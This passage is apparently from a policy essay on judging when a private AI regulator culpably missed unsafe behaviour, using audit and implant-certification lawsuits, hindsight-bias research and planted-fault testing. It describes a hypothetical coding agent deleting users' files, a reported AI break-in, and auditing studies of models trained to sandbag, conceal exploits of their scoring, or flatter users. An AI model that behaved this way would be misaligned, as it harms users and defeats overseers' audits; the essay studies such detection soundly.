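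In July 2018, Rothstein ordered PwC to pay 625 million dollars, and the FDIC (2019) later settled for 335 million. An FDIC board member's *Dissent from Settlement with PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP for Accounting Malpractice at Colonial Bank* (2019) describes the agency's claim that PwC had failed to follow required standards and would otherwise have detected the fraud. The case is a useful guide for AI, but auditors already had written professional standards. There is no equally settled set for testing an AI agent, so the overseer would have to supply more of the argument itself.

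### The implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

Product certifiers are even more like private AI regulators. Under European law, a medical device maker pays a private certifier, called a notified body, to check its factory and products before it can sell the products. A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland to certify its breast implants. From late 2002, PIP secretly filled many of them with a cheap, unapproved silicone gel. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and the health ministry later advised women to have the implants removed.

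TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, each time with advance notice. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had received the implants in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland for 40,000 euros. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. The German courts first ruled against her, partly because announced visits seemed sufficient when there was no reason for suspicion.

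The case then went to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* held that a certifier has no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. The certifier may choose its own methods, within limits, but it has a "duty to be alert". If there is evidence that a device may not meet the legal requirements, it must take all the steps necessary to do its job. The court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), adds that certification exists to protect patients, although national law decides when a patient can claim compensation.

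This is a sensible compromise between a fixed procedure and an unlimited search. A certifier can do inexpensive routine checks while everything looks normal, but has to spend more on investigation when something looks wrong. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a warning sign.

The French courts disagreed about that for years. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland responsible in 2013. DW's *German TÜV 'not at fault' for faulty implants* (2015) reports that an appeal court then found it had "fulfilled its obligations". France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned that decision in 2018. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), the court reasoned that since the auditors said they had checked PIP's records of raw materials, they should have investigated further.

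According to the criminal investigation, those records showed that PIP's purchases of the approved gel fell sharply from 2002 and that it bought none in 2004, when it made about 20,000 of the implants. In 2021, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ruled that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed "the obvious discrepancy" between the gel bought and the implants made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). In *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), the Cour de cassation agreed that the mismatch was an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit.

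An auditor does not need precise stock figures to question a factory that has made thousands of implants and bought no gel for most of a year. TÜV Rheinland made some reasonable points in its defence. It argued that professional standards called for periodic audits and samples, and that matching purchases to production was complicated because an auditor would have to separate one gel from many other materials and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. It also said that the implants had ruptured at an average rate, about 0.04%, from 2002 to 2007. These arguments would carry more weight if gel purchases had fallen only 10% short of what production required.

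The ruling relied heavily on the auditors' admission that they had checked the purchasing accounts. In the German case, the courts recorded that TÜV Rheinland had never inspected PIP's business records. Relying on such an admission creates an awkward incentive, because a certifier that never opened the accounts might have had a better defence. To remove that incentive, an AI overseer should count any warning sign that a competent regulator would have seen, including those in records the real regulator chose not to open.

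The Cour de cassation also limited how far back TÜV Rheinland's responsibility could go. The appeal court had blamed TÜV Rheinland for letting PIP certify its implants from April 2001, but it had also found that the fraud began in late 2002 and that the auditors should have noticed it at their visit of 24 to 26 November 2004. The higher court struck down this part of the ruling as contradictory. A better audit in November 2004 could not have helped a woman who received her implants that spring. Similarly, if the coding agent's regulator approved the agent without fault but ignored a clear warning in month three, the regulator should answer only for deletions that a prompt response would have prevented.

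In a separate case in May 2021, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) also found TÜV Rheinland and its French sister company at fault for a limited period, and awarded the patients provisional sums of 3,000 to 6,000 euros. The company objected that the ruling contradicted both the European judgment and a decision in its favour by the Versailles appeal court, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*. Later awards were larger. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports an average of 16,555 euros for 13 women, according to their lawyers. Courts took about ten years to settle what the certifier should have noticed, even though the facts and the directive were the same.

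### Levels of assurance for AI audits

An overseer could prevent some of these arguments by specifying in advance how thorough an audit must be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, auditors mostly trust what the company tells them, and at the highest they assume it may be trying to cheat. The table is based on their descriptions, and they stress that the costs are very uncertain.

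| Level | Typical length | What it can detect | What it is likely to miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangers that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in safety policies | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, any deliberate concealment | 300,000 to 600,000 dollars |
| 2. Moderate | Several months | Sloppy safety work, test results the company has cherry-picked | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample, sophisticated fraud | 1 million dollars or more |
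| 3. High | Several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend the first level as a minimum for all the most capable AI systems and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the third very difficult today and the fourth infeasible.

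The levels would make "should have detected" much more precise. A regulator that sold a first-level audit should not be at fault for missing an ability that only sophisticated elicitation could reveal, if its report named the level. At the second level, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests, so they would have little excuse for accepting a cherry-picked result in that sample. The coding agent's deletions would be within scope at any level, because Brundage and colleagues list the permanent deletion of critical files among the harms audits should cover.

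But the levels mainly describe how far the auditor trusts the company. They don't give the chance of finding a fault that nobody is hiding, such as a deletion that happens in 1 task in 1,000. A second-level auditor could interview staff for months and still run too few tasks to see such a deletion. An overseer would need to specify both a level and a minimum detection rate for the faults that matter most.

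It would also have to choose the audit level itself, because regulators and developers might both prefer the first level, which costs less and excuses more failures to detect unsafe behaviour. Even a first-level audit would cost an estimated 300,000 dollars or more, at least fifteen times what the coding agent's regulator spent on its runs, although the estimate covers staff and a much wider set of dangers.

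Somebody has to keep these definitions current, and Hadfield and Clark's expert group could do it. The group would give future applicants early guidance and base its first decisions on the applications it received. It might evaluate licence holders often at first, and would probably add more specific measures to its general principle over time.

This is better than writing a detailed rule now and leaving it unchanged for ten years. But if the group learns what is possible mostly from the first applicants, their habits may become the official standard, including the weaknesses of common practice. The group could reduce this risk by running some tests of its own and consulting researchers who do not want a licence. It should also date each definition, so that "state-of-the-art" cannot later be read to include a test invented in response to the harm under investigation.

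### The elements of a culpable miss

Taken literally, the working definition of a culpable miss, as one that a competent regulator would probably have avoided, has a flaw. If a competent test finds a fault 98% of the time, a regulator that ran exactly that test and was unlucky has still missed something that a competent regulator would probably have found. The definition therefore needs to require that the regulator actually fell short. A miss is culpable if all four of these conditions hold:

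1. The unsafe behaviour was present in the version the regulator tested, and the approval covered it.
2. Evidence of the behaviour, or a method that would have revealed it, was accessible at the time.
3. The regulator did less than a minimally competent one would have done with a reasonable budget and the access it had or could have demanded. Failing to follow up a warning sign counts as doing less.
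4. The work it left out would probably have revealed the behaviour.

Suppose the coding agent's regulator ran 1,900 of its 2,000 test tasks in empty folders and gave an unqualified approval. Investigators then run a stored copy of the approved version and find that it deletes data in about 1 in 1,000 realistic tasks, so the first condition holds. The second also holds, because anybody could have put files in the folders and compared the list of files before and after each task. This check is the equivalent of matching gel to implants, and a computer can do it almost for free.

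A minimally competent regulator would have put something deletable in most of the folders, whatever its rivals did, so the third condition holds too. If the 1,900 wasted tasks had been realistic, they would have had an 85% chance of revealing the fault. The fourth condition requires only that detection be more likely than not, so the regulator is culpable for missing the fault.

If the agent deletes data in only 1 task in 10,000, the verdict is less obvious because it depends on which tests a competent regulator would have run. The regulator was just as careless, but 1,900 ordinary tasks with files would have had only a 17% chance of revealing the fault. If a competent regulator would have run only those, the miss was not culpable, although the overseer might still want to act on the careless testing. But a competent regulator might have made half of the tasks harder, with nearly full disks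 and vague instructions. If those conditions make deletion ten times as likely, the chance rises to 65% and the miss becomes culpable. A competent regulator would probably have thought to test nearly full disks, even without a published method, because running out of space is such a common reason to delete files.

A regulator can be at fault for missing a problem, even after a good test, if it overlooked warning signs. Suppose it ran 4,000 realistic tasks and saw no deletions, but in three of them the agent tried to remove a neighbouring folder and failed only because it lacked permission. The automatic grader passed all three because no data was lost. A competent regulator would have looked for such attempts and investigated them. It might have run 300 more tasks on nearly full disks where the agent did have permission, which would very probably have revealed a 1-in-1,000 fault.

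A developer's dishonesty will sometimes excuse a regulator's failure to detect unsafe behaviour. If the developer claims that the agent always asks before deleting anything, the regulator can check this by giving it some files to delete. Believing the claim without checking would be much like accepting Taylor, Bean & Whitaker's mortgages without looking at the documents. But if the developer supplies a specially cautious version of the agent for testing and sells a different one, a first-level auditor would probably have no way to tell. A second-level auditor is supposed to verify that the version it tests is the one customers receive, so if it skipped that step, it should be held responsible for the deletions that followed.

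## Judging a decision after the outcome is known

Whoever applies these four conditions to the coding agent will already know that it deleted people's files. An overseer who knows where the fault was will tend to think that any competent regulator would have looked there.

Psychologists describe two errors people make when they judge a decision after learning its outcome. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable after learning that it happened. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision more harshly because it turned out badly. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, a law article, describes outcome bias as assuming that people who cause accidents have been careless. An overseer with hindsight bias might think the evidence before approval pointed to a 50% chance of a deletion fault when it pointed to 5%. An overseer with outcome bias might accept the 5% estimate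 and still call the regulator careless because so many people lost their work.

### How knowing the outcome changes judgments

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, describes a study in which students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Some students estimated the chances of four possible endings without knowing the real one. Others made the same estimates after reading that a particular ending had happened, which was usually untrue. Reading that an ending had happened raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

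Knowing the outcome also affected which facts the students thought mattered. One fact was that British officers had learned caution only after early defeats. Students who read that the British had won rated its importance at 5.78 out of 7, while students who did not know the outcome rated it at 4.28.

Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as if they did not know the ending, but they still rated the reported ending 9.2 points more likely than uninformed students did. When he asked a further group to guess how uninformed students had answered, the difference was 8.7 points. An overseer has a very similar task, because they must work out how things looked to somebody else before the harm.

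FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. The size of the effect in his short passages is therefore uncertain, but other researchers have found hindsight bias in settings more like an overseer's.

*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) used Judge Hand's formula to test whether knowing the outcome changes how people judge a decision. In the study, 76 Stanford students listened to a recording about a city that had built a drawbridge. Paying someone to operate the bridge through the winter would cost $100,000 a year and prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth the money if the annual chance of a flood was above 10%. Some students heard the evidence as presented at a planning hearing before the winter, and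 24% of them would have hired the operator. The others heard nearly identical evidence as presented at a trial after a flood, and 57% of them held the city liable for not hiring one.

About half of the trial students also heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to think of ways the events could have turned out differently. The warning had no detectable effect. Of the students who heard it, 56% held the city liable, compared with 58% of those who did not.

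This was a small experiment, and the students did not discuss the case as a jury would. A trial may also encourage people to look for someone to blame. But the students had an exact numerical rule and all the figures except one. An AI overseer will usually have less, so Hand's formula alone won't protect a regulator from hindsight. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that some students may have decided who was to blame first and then picked a probability above or below 10% to match.

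### Experiments on judges

Training and experience do not reliably prevent hindsight bias. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, tested American federal magistrate judges on a case in which a prisoner had appealed against a penalty for repeating baseless claims. They told each judge one of three results of the appeal and asked which had been most likely. Guthrie (2007), in *Misjudging*, reports that 81.5% of the judges told that the penalty had been upheld chose that result, compared with 27.8% and 40.4% of the judges told the other two results.

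Predicting an appeal is different from deciding whether somebody was careless. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes a more direct test of the second task, in which 84 German judges assessed a negligence case, some knowing the outcome and others not. As the title indicates, knowing the outcome biased their judgments.

Duh and Lin (2010) found in *Outcome Knowledge, Experience, and Judges’ Evaluation of Audit Quality* that judges in Taiwan rated an audit lower if they knew the outcome, although the effect was weaker among more experienced judges. The first people to investigate an AI overseer will have no such experience with AI.

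Some studies, however, suggest that hindsight does not always bias judges' decisions. Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011), in *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight*, asked 900 American judges whether the police had enough evidence to justify a search. Judges who knew what the search had found gave different estimates of what it was likely to find, but they ruled much as the other judges did. Guthrie also cites a study by Viscusi that found little hindsight bias among judges at a conference on law and economics.

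American law on police searches is very detailed, so perhaps the judges relied on settled rules instead of their own sense of what was likely. If so, an overseer would do better with a specific written standard, such as a minimum detection rate for a named fault, than with a general duty to be careful.

### When a bad outcome is real evidence

An overseer should not ignore the outcome. Wittlin's *Hindsight Evidence* points out that a bad outcome can be evidence of a bad decision. That evidence is weaker if a good decision would often have led to the same outcome.

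Suppose one regulator in ten tests coding agents mostly in empty folders and has a 10% chance of finding the 1-in-1,000 deletion fault. The other nine use realistic tasks and have an 86% chance. In 1,000 tests of agents with this fault, the careless regulators miss it about 90 times and the careful ones about 122 times. An overseer who knows only that a regulator missed the fault should raise the probability that it was careless from 10% to just over 40%. If the fault occurs in only 1 task in 10,000, careful regulators usually miss it too, and the probability rises only to about 12%.

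In *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, Peecher and Piercey (2008) compared people's judgments of auditors with calculations of this kind based on each person's own prior beliefs. People judged auditors too harshly when negligence was fairly unlikely and too leniently when it was fairly likely. *Judging Auditor Negligence*, a later paper, puts the upper limit of the harsh range at a 40% probability of negligence.

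Making investigators pay less attention to outcomes would help careful regulators who were unlucky, but it would also help careless ones, whom people may already judge too leniently.

### The approvals that nobody reviews

An overseer will investigate approvals that ended in harm but rarely look at similar ones that did not. This makes warning signs seem more informative than they were.

Suppose that 2% of approved systems later do serious harm. Suppose also that a warning sign, such as an agent trying to leave its folder, appears in the test records of 80% of these bad systems and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 approvals, the numbers would be as follows.

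| | Warning sign | No warning sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad systems | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound systems | 196 | 784 | 980 |
| All systems | 212 | 788 | 1,000 |

Of the 212 systems with the sign, only 16, or about 7.5%, were bad, so refusing every system with the sign would have blocked 196 sound ones. An investigator who opens only the files on the 20 bad systems, however, will find the sign in 16 of them and may conclude that a competent regulator would have refused approval.

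The sign could still have been worth following up. If a further test costs 3,000 dollars, testing all 212 systems costs 636,000 dollars, or about 40,000 dollars for each bad system among them. That is cheap if each bad system does 10 million dollars of harm, so a regulator that did nothing about the sign would be at fault. The fault would be much less clear if following up meant delaying every release by three months.

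The problem gets worse when investigators choose the warning signs after the harm. If they examine 50 features of a test file, and each feature appears in a fifth of files with nothing wrong, such a file will have ten of them on average. Somebody who knows that the system did harm could present those ten as ignored warnings. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the American failure to anticipate the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." In *Hindsight bias*, he writes that the American naval commander got the blame for missing signals that were buried in noise.

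Some signs, such as PIP's missing gel purchases, would stand out in any comparison. For weaker signs, the overseer has to look at files from cases where nothing was wrong before deciding how much the signs should have worried the regulator.

### Reviewing the file without the outcome

The most direct remedy is blind review, in which the overseer gives the regulator's file, as it stood on the day of approval, to reviewers who do not know what happened next. The reviewers say whether they would have approved the system and what else they would have tested. The students at the planning hearing were in effect blind reviewers of the city's decision, and the gap between 24% and 57% shows how much knowing the outcome can affect a judgment.

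Courts could do something similar by splitting a trial, so that jurors judge the defendant's conduct before they hear about the outcome. Kamin and Rachlinski cite research suggesting that split trials may reduce findings of liability. But they say that nobody has split a trial specifically to hide the outcome, and that jurors would probably realise there had been an accident.

Blind reviewers can judge only whether the regulator did less than a competent regulator would have. Someone who knows about the deletions must still establish that the approved version had the fault and that the missing work would probably have revealed it. The overseer therefore needs two teams that do not talk to each other, and someone outside both teams to remove everything added to the file after approval.

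A reviewer who receives a single file will guess that something went wrong. The overseer can make the failed case harder to identify by mixing its file with, say, nine files on similar systems with no known harm. If the reviewers criticise the failed file for using crude workspaces but say the same about six of the others, that weakness probably did not make this regulator unusual, although the whole industry may still be at fault.

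Mixing the files would also show investigators how often a warning sign appears in sound systems. The case for mixing them rests mainly on that arithmetic, because there are no licensed AI regulators to try it on. Reading ten files takes about ten times as much work as reading one, and rival regulators would have to share confidential test records. The overseer should draw the comparison files at random, because it could otherwise make a regulator look bad by choosing nine excellent ones.

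If blind review is too expensive, investigators can at least, before reaching a verdict, write down how else the case might have turned out. Kamin and Rachlinski note that in the experiments where such exercises reduced hindsight bias, participants had to state their reasons or list supporting facts, while the students in their own experiment only had to think about alternatives. Writing costs almost nothing, but they knew of no technique that removed the bias completely.

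### Recording claims before approval

People also misremember what they expected. Fischhoff describes a study in which participants estimated the chances of possible events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually gave to events they believed had happened. An honest tester might similarly tell an investigator that she had always worried about deletions, when she had hardly thought about them.

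A regulator can avoid relying on memory by recording its expected detection rates before approval. The coding agent's regulator could have written that its test had an 86% chance of finding a deletion fault that occurred in 1 in 1,000 realistic tasks, and an 18% chance of finding one that occurred in 1 in 10,000. If the rarer fault later appeared, nobody could reasonably claim that the regulator had promised to find it. Keeping the record would take little extra work, because a regulator needs these figures to plan its test anyway.

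The regulator would have a reason to record low rates to protect itself, so the overseer would still need to set a minimum. The recorded rates could also be wrong, as they would be if most of the tasks took place in empty folders. Somebody would have to check them, for example by planting known faults. The rates also would not cover dangers the regulator had not thought of.

### Repeating the test

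The overseer could also measure what competent regulators would have found. It would give several independent teams a stored copy of the approved version, the original budget and access, and only the tools that existed on the approval date. It would ask them to look for unsafe behaviour but would not tell them about the deletions.

With five teams, the overseer might ask whether at least three found the fault. If a competent team has an 86% chance of finding it, at least three of the five will do so about 98% of the time. If the chance is only 18%, the figure falls to about 4%. Repeat testing can therefore settle clear cases quite reliably, but it is much less reliable in closer ones. For example, a fault that competent teams find 40% of the time will turn up in at least three of the five tests about 32% of the time.

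For the coding agent, five repeats would cost 100,000 dollars in runs, plus staff. For a broader audit, five repeats would cost at least 1.5 million dollars by Brundage and colleagues' estimate, even at the lowest AI Assurance Level. Spending this much would make sense only after a serious harm or when a regulator's licence was at stake.

Testers can also restore old software more easily than they can forget what they have learned since the approval date. A team that has read about coding agents deleting files will probably test for deletions, even if it uses only the tools available on that date. The overseer could ask for a ranked list of dangers to test, with reasons based on material published before approval, but this would only partly solve the problem.

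### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a regulator from penalty if it followed a set procedure, which reduces the influence of hindsight. Kamin and Rachlinski argue that people who expect harsh judgments in hindsight will spend more on precautions than the benefits justify. A safe harbour would reduce that pressure, making regulators less tempted to turn away risky customers.

But a regulator can follow this procedure, like any set procedure, and still test badly. A narrower rule would work better. It could protect a regulator that ran 3,000 realistic tasks from the complaint that it should have run more, without excusing it for ignoring a warning sign.

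Even that rule would leave some room for hindsight in judging what is "realistic". If the agent turns out to delete data only in projects with months of leftover files, any test without such files will look unrealistic afterwards. The procedure would have to specify beforehand what a realistic workspace contains.

### Famous incidents and missing models

Blind review works best when the reviewers have not heard of the harm. By October 2026, it would be very hard to find experts in AI testing who did not know that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July. Even with the names removed from the file, an expert would recognise the incident from the type of test and the date.

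The overseer could avoid this by arranging some reviews before anything goes wrong. If it sent a random tenth of all approvals to a second team straight away, later events could not affect that team's opinions. But about nine in ten incidents would involve systems outside the sample, unless the overseer reviewed a larger share of the most dangerous systems.

After a famous incident, the overseer could instead ask blind reviewers to assess the same regulator's other approvals from the same months. Those approvals led to no disaster that the reviewers could recognise. If the regulator tested every coding agent in an empty folder, the reviewers would probably notice, but this would be weaker evidence about the approval that preceded the incident.

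An older language model could also suggest a test plan without knowing what had happened, provided its training data ended before the incident and it had no internet access. It might overlook things that a competent tester would think of, so its suggestions could better support a verdict against the regulator than one in the regulator's favour.

Repeat testing is impossible if the developer has deleted the approved version. A newer version is a poor substitute, because the developer may have fixed the fault or introduced others. The overseer should therefore approve a version only on the condition that the developer preserves it.

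| What to preserve | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The approved model, with its settings, instructions and tools | Checking that the fault was present and repeating the test |
| The test tasks, workspaces and automatic grader | Working out what the regulator's test could detect |
| The complete record of every run | Finding evidence that the regulator already held |
| The test plan, expected detection rates and requests for access | Establishing what the regulator expected and what the developer refused |
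| The same material for systems that have caused no harm | Supplying comparison files for blind review |

The last row is the easiest to neglect, because people don't expect to need the records of a successful approval. If the agent uses websites or other outside services, the records should also include their replies, because the services will have changed by the time anyone repeats the test. Even with these recordings, investigators should compare how often the agent deletes data rather than try to reproduce one particular deletion.

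Storage should be fairly cheap. A model made of a trillion numbers, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Security costs more, because a thief could misuse a stolen copy of a dangerous model. The developer could keep the copy and give the overseer a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. The fingerprint would reveal a substitution but would not stop the developer from losing the file.

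The overseer must also decide how long test records and a working copy of the model must be kept. The coding agent's deletions came to light after six months, but in 2023 France's highest civil court was still ruling on what TÜV Rheinland should have noticed in November 2004. Test records are easy enough to keep for 19 years, but keeping a 2026 model working until 2045 would also mean preserving the software, and perhaps the hardware, it runs on.

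## Testing regulators with planted faults

Blind review and repeat testing help an overseer judge past failures. The overseer could also measure how good a regulator is before anything goes wrong, by giving it systems with known defects added on purpose and counting how many it finds. With these planted faults, the overseer does not need to decide afterwards how obvious each one should have looked.

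Bova and colleagues say it is unclear what detection rate private regulators would achieve. They suggest that the government or an independent observer could estimate it from the reliability of current audits of advanced AI in related sectors, but they worry that the estimate might come too late to change course. A low rate might mean that regulators lack time or staff, or have failed to anticipate a new danger. If detection is too difficult, larger payments are unlikely to help.

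Planted faults could help separate these causes. If a regulator finds 8 of 20 faults in its usual week and 15 of 20 similar ones when it has a month, it was probably short of time. If the extra time makes no difference, the regulator may need better methods.

### Open and covert tests

Medical laboratories already take open proficiency tests. An organiser who knows what is in a sample sends it to each laboratory and checks the laboratory's answer. An overseer of AI regulators could send every regulator the same set of faulty coding agents. This would make regulators easy to compare, but they would know they were being tested and would probably assign their best people. The score would therefore measure what a regulator can do, which may be better than what it usually does.

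Airport security agencies also use covert tests, in which undercover inspectors try to carry imitation weapons past the screeners. An AI developer could similarly submit a faulty version of its system as if for routine review. That would test the regulator's everyday work, but the developer would have to cooperate, and a developer that liked the regulator might warn it. The overseer would also have to make sure that nobody released the faulty version if the regulator approved it.

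The overseer could plant a fault in the coding agent by paying the developer to train a version that deletes leftover files whenever the disk is nearly full. If the disk is nearly full in 1 realistic task in 1,000, the planted fault is as rare as the real one. A few dozen runs on nearly full disks will show whether the agent deletes the files every time, whereas verifying a fault that occurred at random in 1 task in 1,000 would take many thousands of runs.

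The test must include some systems without planted faults, because otherwise a regulator that judged every system unsafe would get a perfect score. These systems may still have faults of their own, so the overseer should investigate any fault the regulator reports in them before counting it as a false alarm.

### Re-examining systems at random

Planted faults measure how well a regulator finds the kinds of faults the overseer thought to plant. Random re-examination can also reveal faults that nobody planted. Hadfield and Clark propose random audits of bank transactions, which would do this, and test attacks on drones, which are closer to planted faults.

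A count of missed faults does not give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many faults there were to find. The overseer can estimate the rate by having a second team test a random sample of the systems that the regulator examined, in the versions it first received. The sample has to include systems that the regulator rejected or sent back for repair, or it would leave out most of the regulator's successes. The estimate is then

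detection rate ≈ faults that both found / faults that the second team found.

Suppose the second team finds 30 faults and the regulator had already reported 18 of them. The estimated detection rate is 18/30, or 60%. If the regulator had reported 24 faults altogether, there were probably about 24 / 0.6 = 40 faults in total, of which the regulator and the second team together found 36. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many appear in a second catch.

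This works only if the two teams' successes are independent. If both test in empty folders, they will overlook the same deletions and the estimate will be too high. Random samples also contain few serious faults. If 2% of approved systems later do serious harm, a sample of 50 approvals will contain one such system on average. For rare dangers, the overseer will learn more from planting faults than from waiting to find real ones.

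### How much a score can tell

A regulator that finds 12 of 20 planted faults has a measured detection rate of 60%. Its true rate could easily be 45% or 75%, since it might have been lucky or unlucky with these faults. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of such tests. Here the interval is roughly 39% to 78%.

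With p as the measured rate and n as the number of faults, the margin on each side is approximately

2 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

Halving the margin therefore takes about four times as many faults. The table shows what happens if the overseer sets a pass mark of 60% and tests one regulator with a true rate of 50% and another with a true rate of 70%.

| Planted faults | 95% interval for a score of 60% | Chance that the 50% regulator passes | Chance that the 70% regulator fails |
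|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% to 83% | 38% | 15% |
| 20 | 39% to 78% | 25% | 11% |
| 50 | 46% to 72% | 10% | 5% |
| 100 | 50% to 69% | 3% | 1% |

With 20 faults, the worse regulator passes a quarter of the time. If each fault needs its own test of 2,000 runs at 10 dollars per run, testing a regulator costs 400,000 dollars with 20 faults and 2 million with 100. Putting several faults into one system would be cheaper, but finding one might lead the regulator to the others, in which case the results would no longer be independent.

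The overseer can learn more from a small test by planting the same faults for two regulators to find and looking at those that only one of them found. If there are six such faults and the same regulator found them all, luck is an unlikely explanation, because two equally good regulators would produce such a one-sided result only about 3% of the time.

Small tests are much better at exposing regulators whose methods barely work. Suppose the overseer plants five 1-in-1,000 deletion faults and expects each regulator to find at least three. A regulator that tests mostly in empty folders and has a 10% chance of finding each fault would pass less than 1% of the time. One that uses realistic tasks and has an 86% chance would fail about 2% of the time. A small test could therefore remove ineffective regulators from the market, but it could not rank the rest.

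### Experiments with hidden behaviour

Researchers have run similar tests on AI models, though not on licensed regulators. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK AI Security Institute. One team trained two models to sandbag, or hide what they could do, on certain tests, and gave three others odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

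The testers first spent 160 person-hours reading test records, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal workings. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. They then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

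The testers did slightly worse than random guessing would have done on average. A score based only on faults found would have hidden this by ignoring their false accusations. But Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and ten models, including those from a practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate. The 95% interval for two correct answers out of five is about 12% to 77%.

Human teams have sometimes done better. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and others, four teams looked for a hidden objective in a model trained to exploit flaws in how it was scored and to conceal that it did so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found it. This is encouraging, but all four teams examined the same model, so the result is weak evidence of how they would have done on another.

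A team that has learned the answer cannot take the same test again, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the tester. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour appeared in four models, which differed in how they had learned it and how they had learned to conceal it. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

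The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool. The test was generous by a regulator's standards, because the agent knew there was something to find and could make ten guesses, only one of which had to be right. A regulator that listed ten possible faults for every real one would raise many false alarms.

The averages also hide large differences between behaviours. Using chat alone, the agent identified models that withheld information to protect animals in 60 of 64 runs, but those that deferred to users even when the users were wrong in only 17 of 64. An overseer that planted mostly obvious faults could make almost any regulator look competent. Running the same test more times would not correct this, because repeated runs on one behaviour provide evidence about only that behaviour.

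### What access changes

What a tester can fairly be expected to detect depends on their access to the model, but these experiments do not support a simple rule that more access means more detection.

| Test | What the testers could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, one human team | Test records, prompts and the models' internal workings | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| The same team, with 80 more hours | The right to train the models as well | 2 of 5 |
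| Sheshadri and colleagues, an AI agent and 56 models | Ordinary chat | 35.5% of runs |
| The same agent | Chat and a tool that starts many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| The same agent | Chat and a tool that alters the model's internal workings to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The right to train a model can greatly help a regulator uncover abilities the model hides. In the sandbagging contest, training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it had occurred. Removing it may be enough for a regulator that wants to know how dangerous a model could be.

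The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that the promising methods need more of this access than external evaluators usually get, and that methods using only a model's outputs were largely ineffective. If a regulator could only send prompts, it would therefore be harsh to blame it for missing a well-trained sandbagger.

In the 56-model experiment, access to the models' internal workings helped much less. On the group of models that was easiest to investigate, five tools that used this access raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, the same tools lowered the rate by almost four percentage points. The tool meant to make models more honest often led them to admit to faults they did not have, which the agent then wasted time investigating.

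A tester may also fail to use the access it has. One option let the agent give a model raw text to continue, outside the usual conversation format, but the agent never tried it in two thirds of the runs where it was available. The same basic technique became the best tool in the experiment when a second AI model wrote many different openings. An overseer should therefore ask whether a competent regulator could have turned its access into a working test, not just whether it had access.

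The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but gave little or no advantage on models that had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Its 58% average across these 56 models is therefore not a fair measure of how likely a regulator should have been to find a new fault.

### Judging a later miss

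Suppose the coding agent's regulator took a planted-fault test in the spring, and the overseer is now investigating the deletions. The most useful figures may be the other regulators' scores. A regulator is to blame for a miss only if the work it omitted would probably have revealed the fault, and the overseer can estimate that probability from these scores, which were recorded before anyone knew about the harm. If regulators using realistic workspaces had found 80 of 100 similar planted deletions, the overseer would have good evidence that testing in such a workspace would have revealed the real ones. If they had found only 15, the regulator would have a much better defence.

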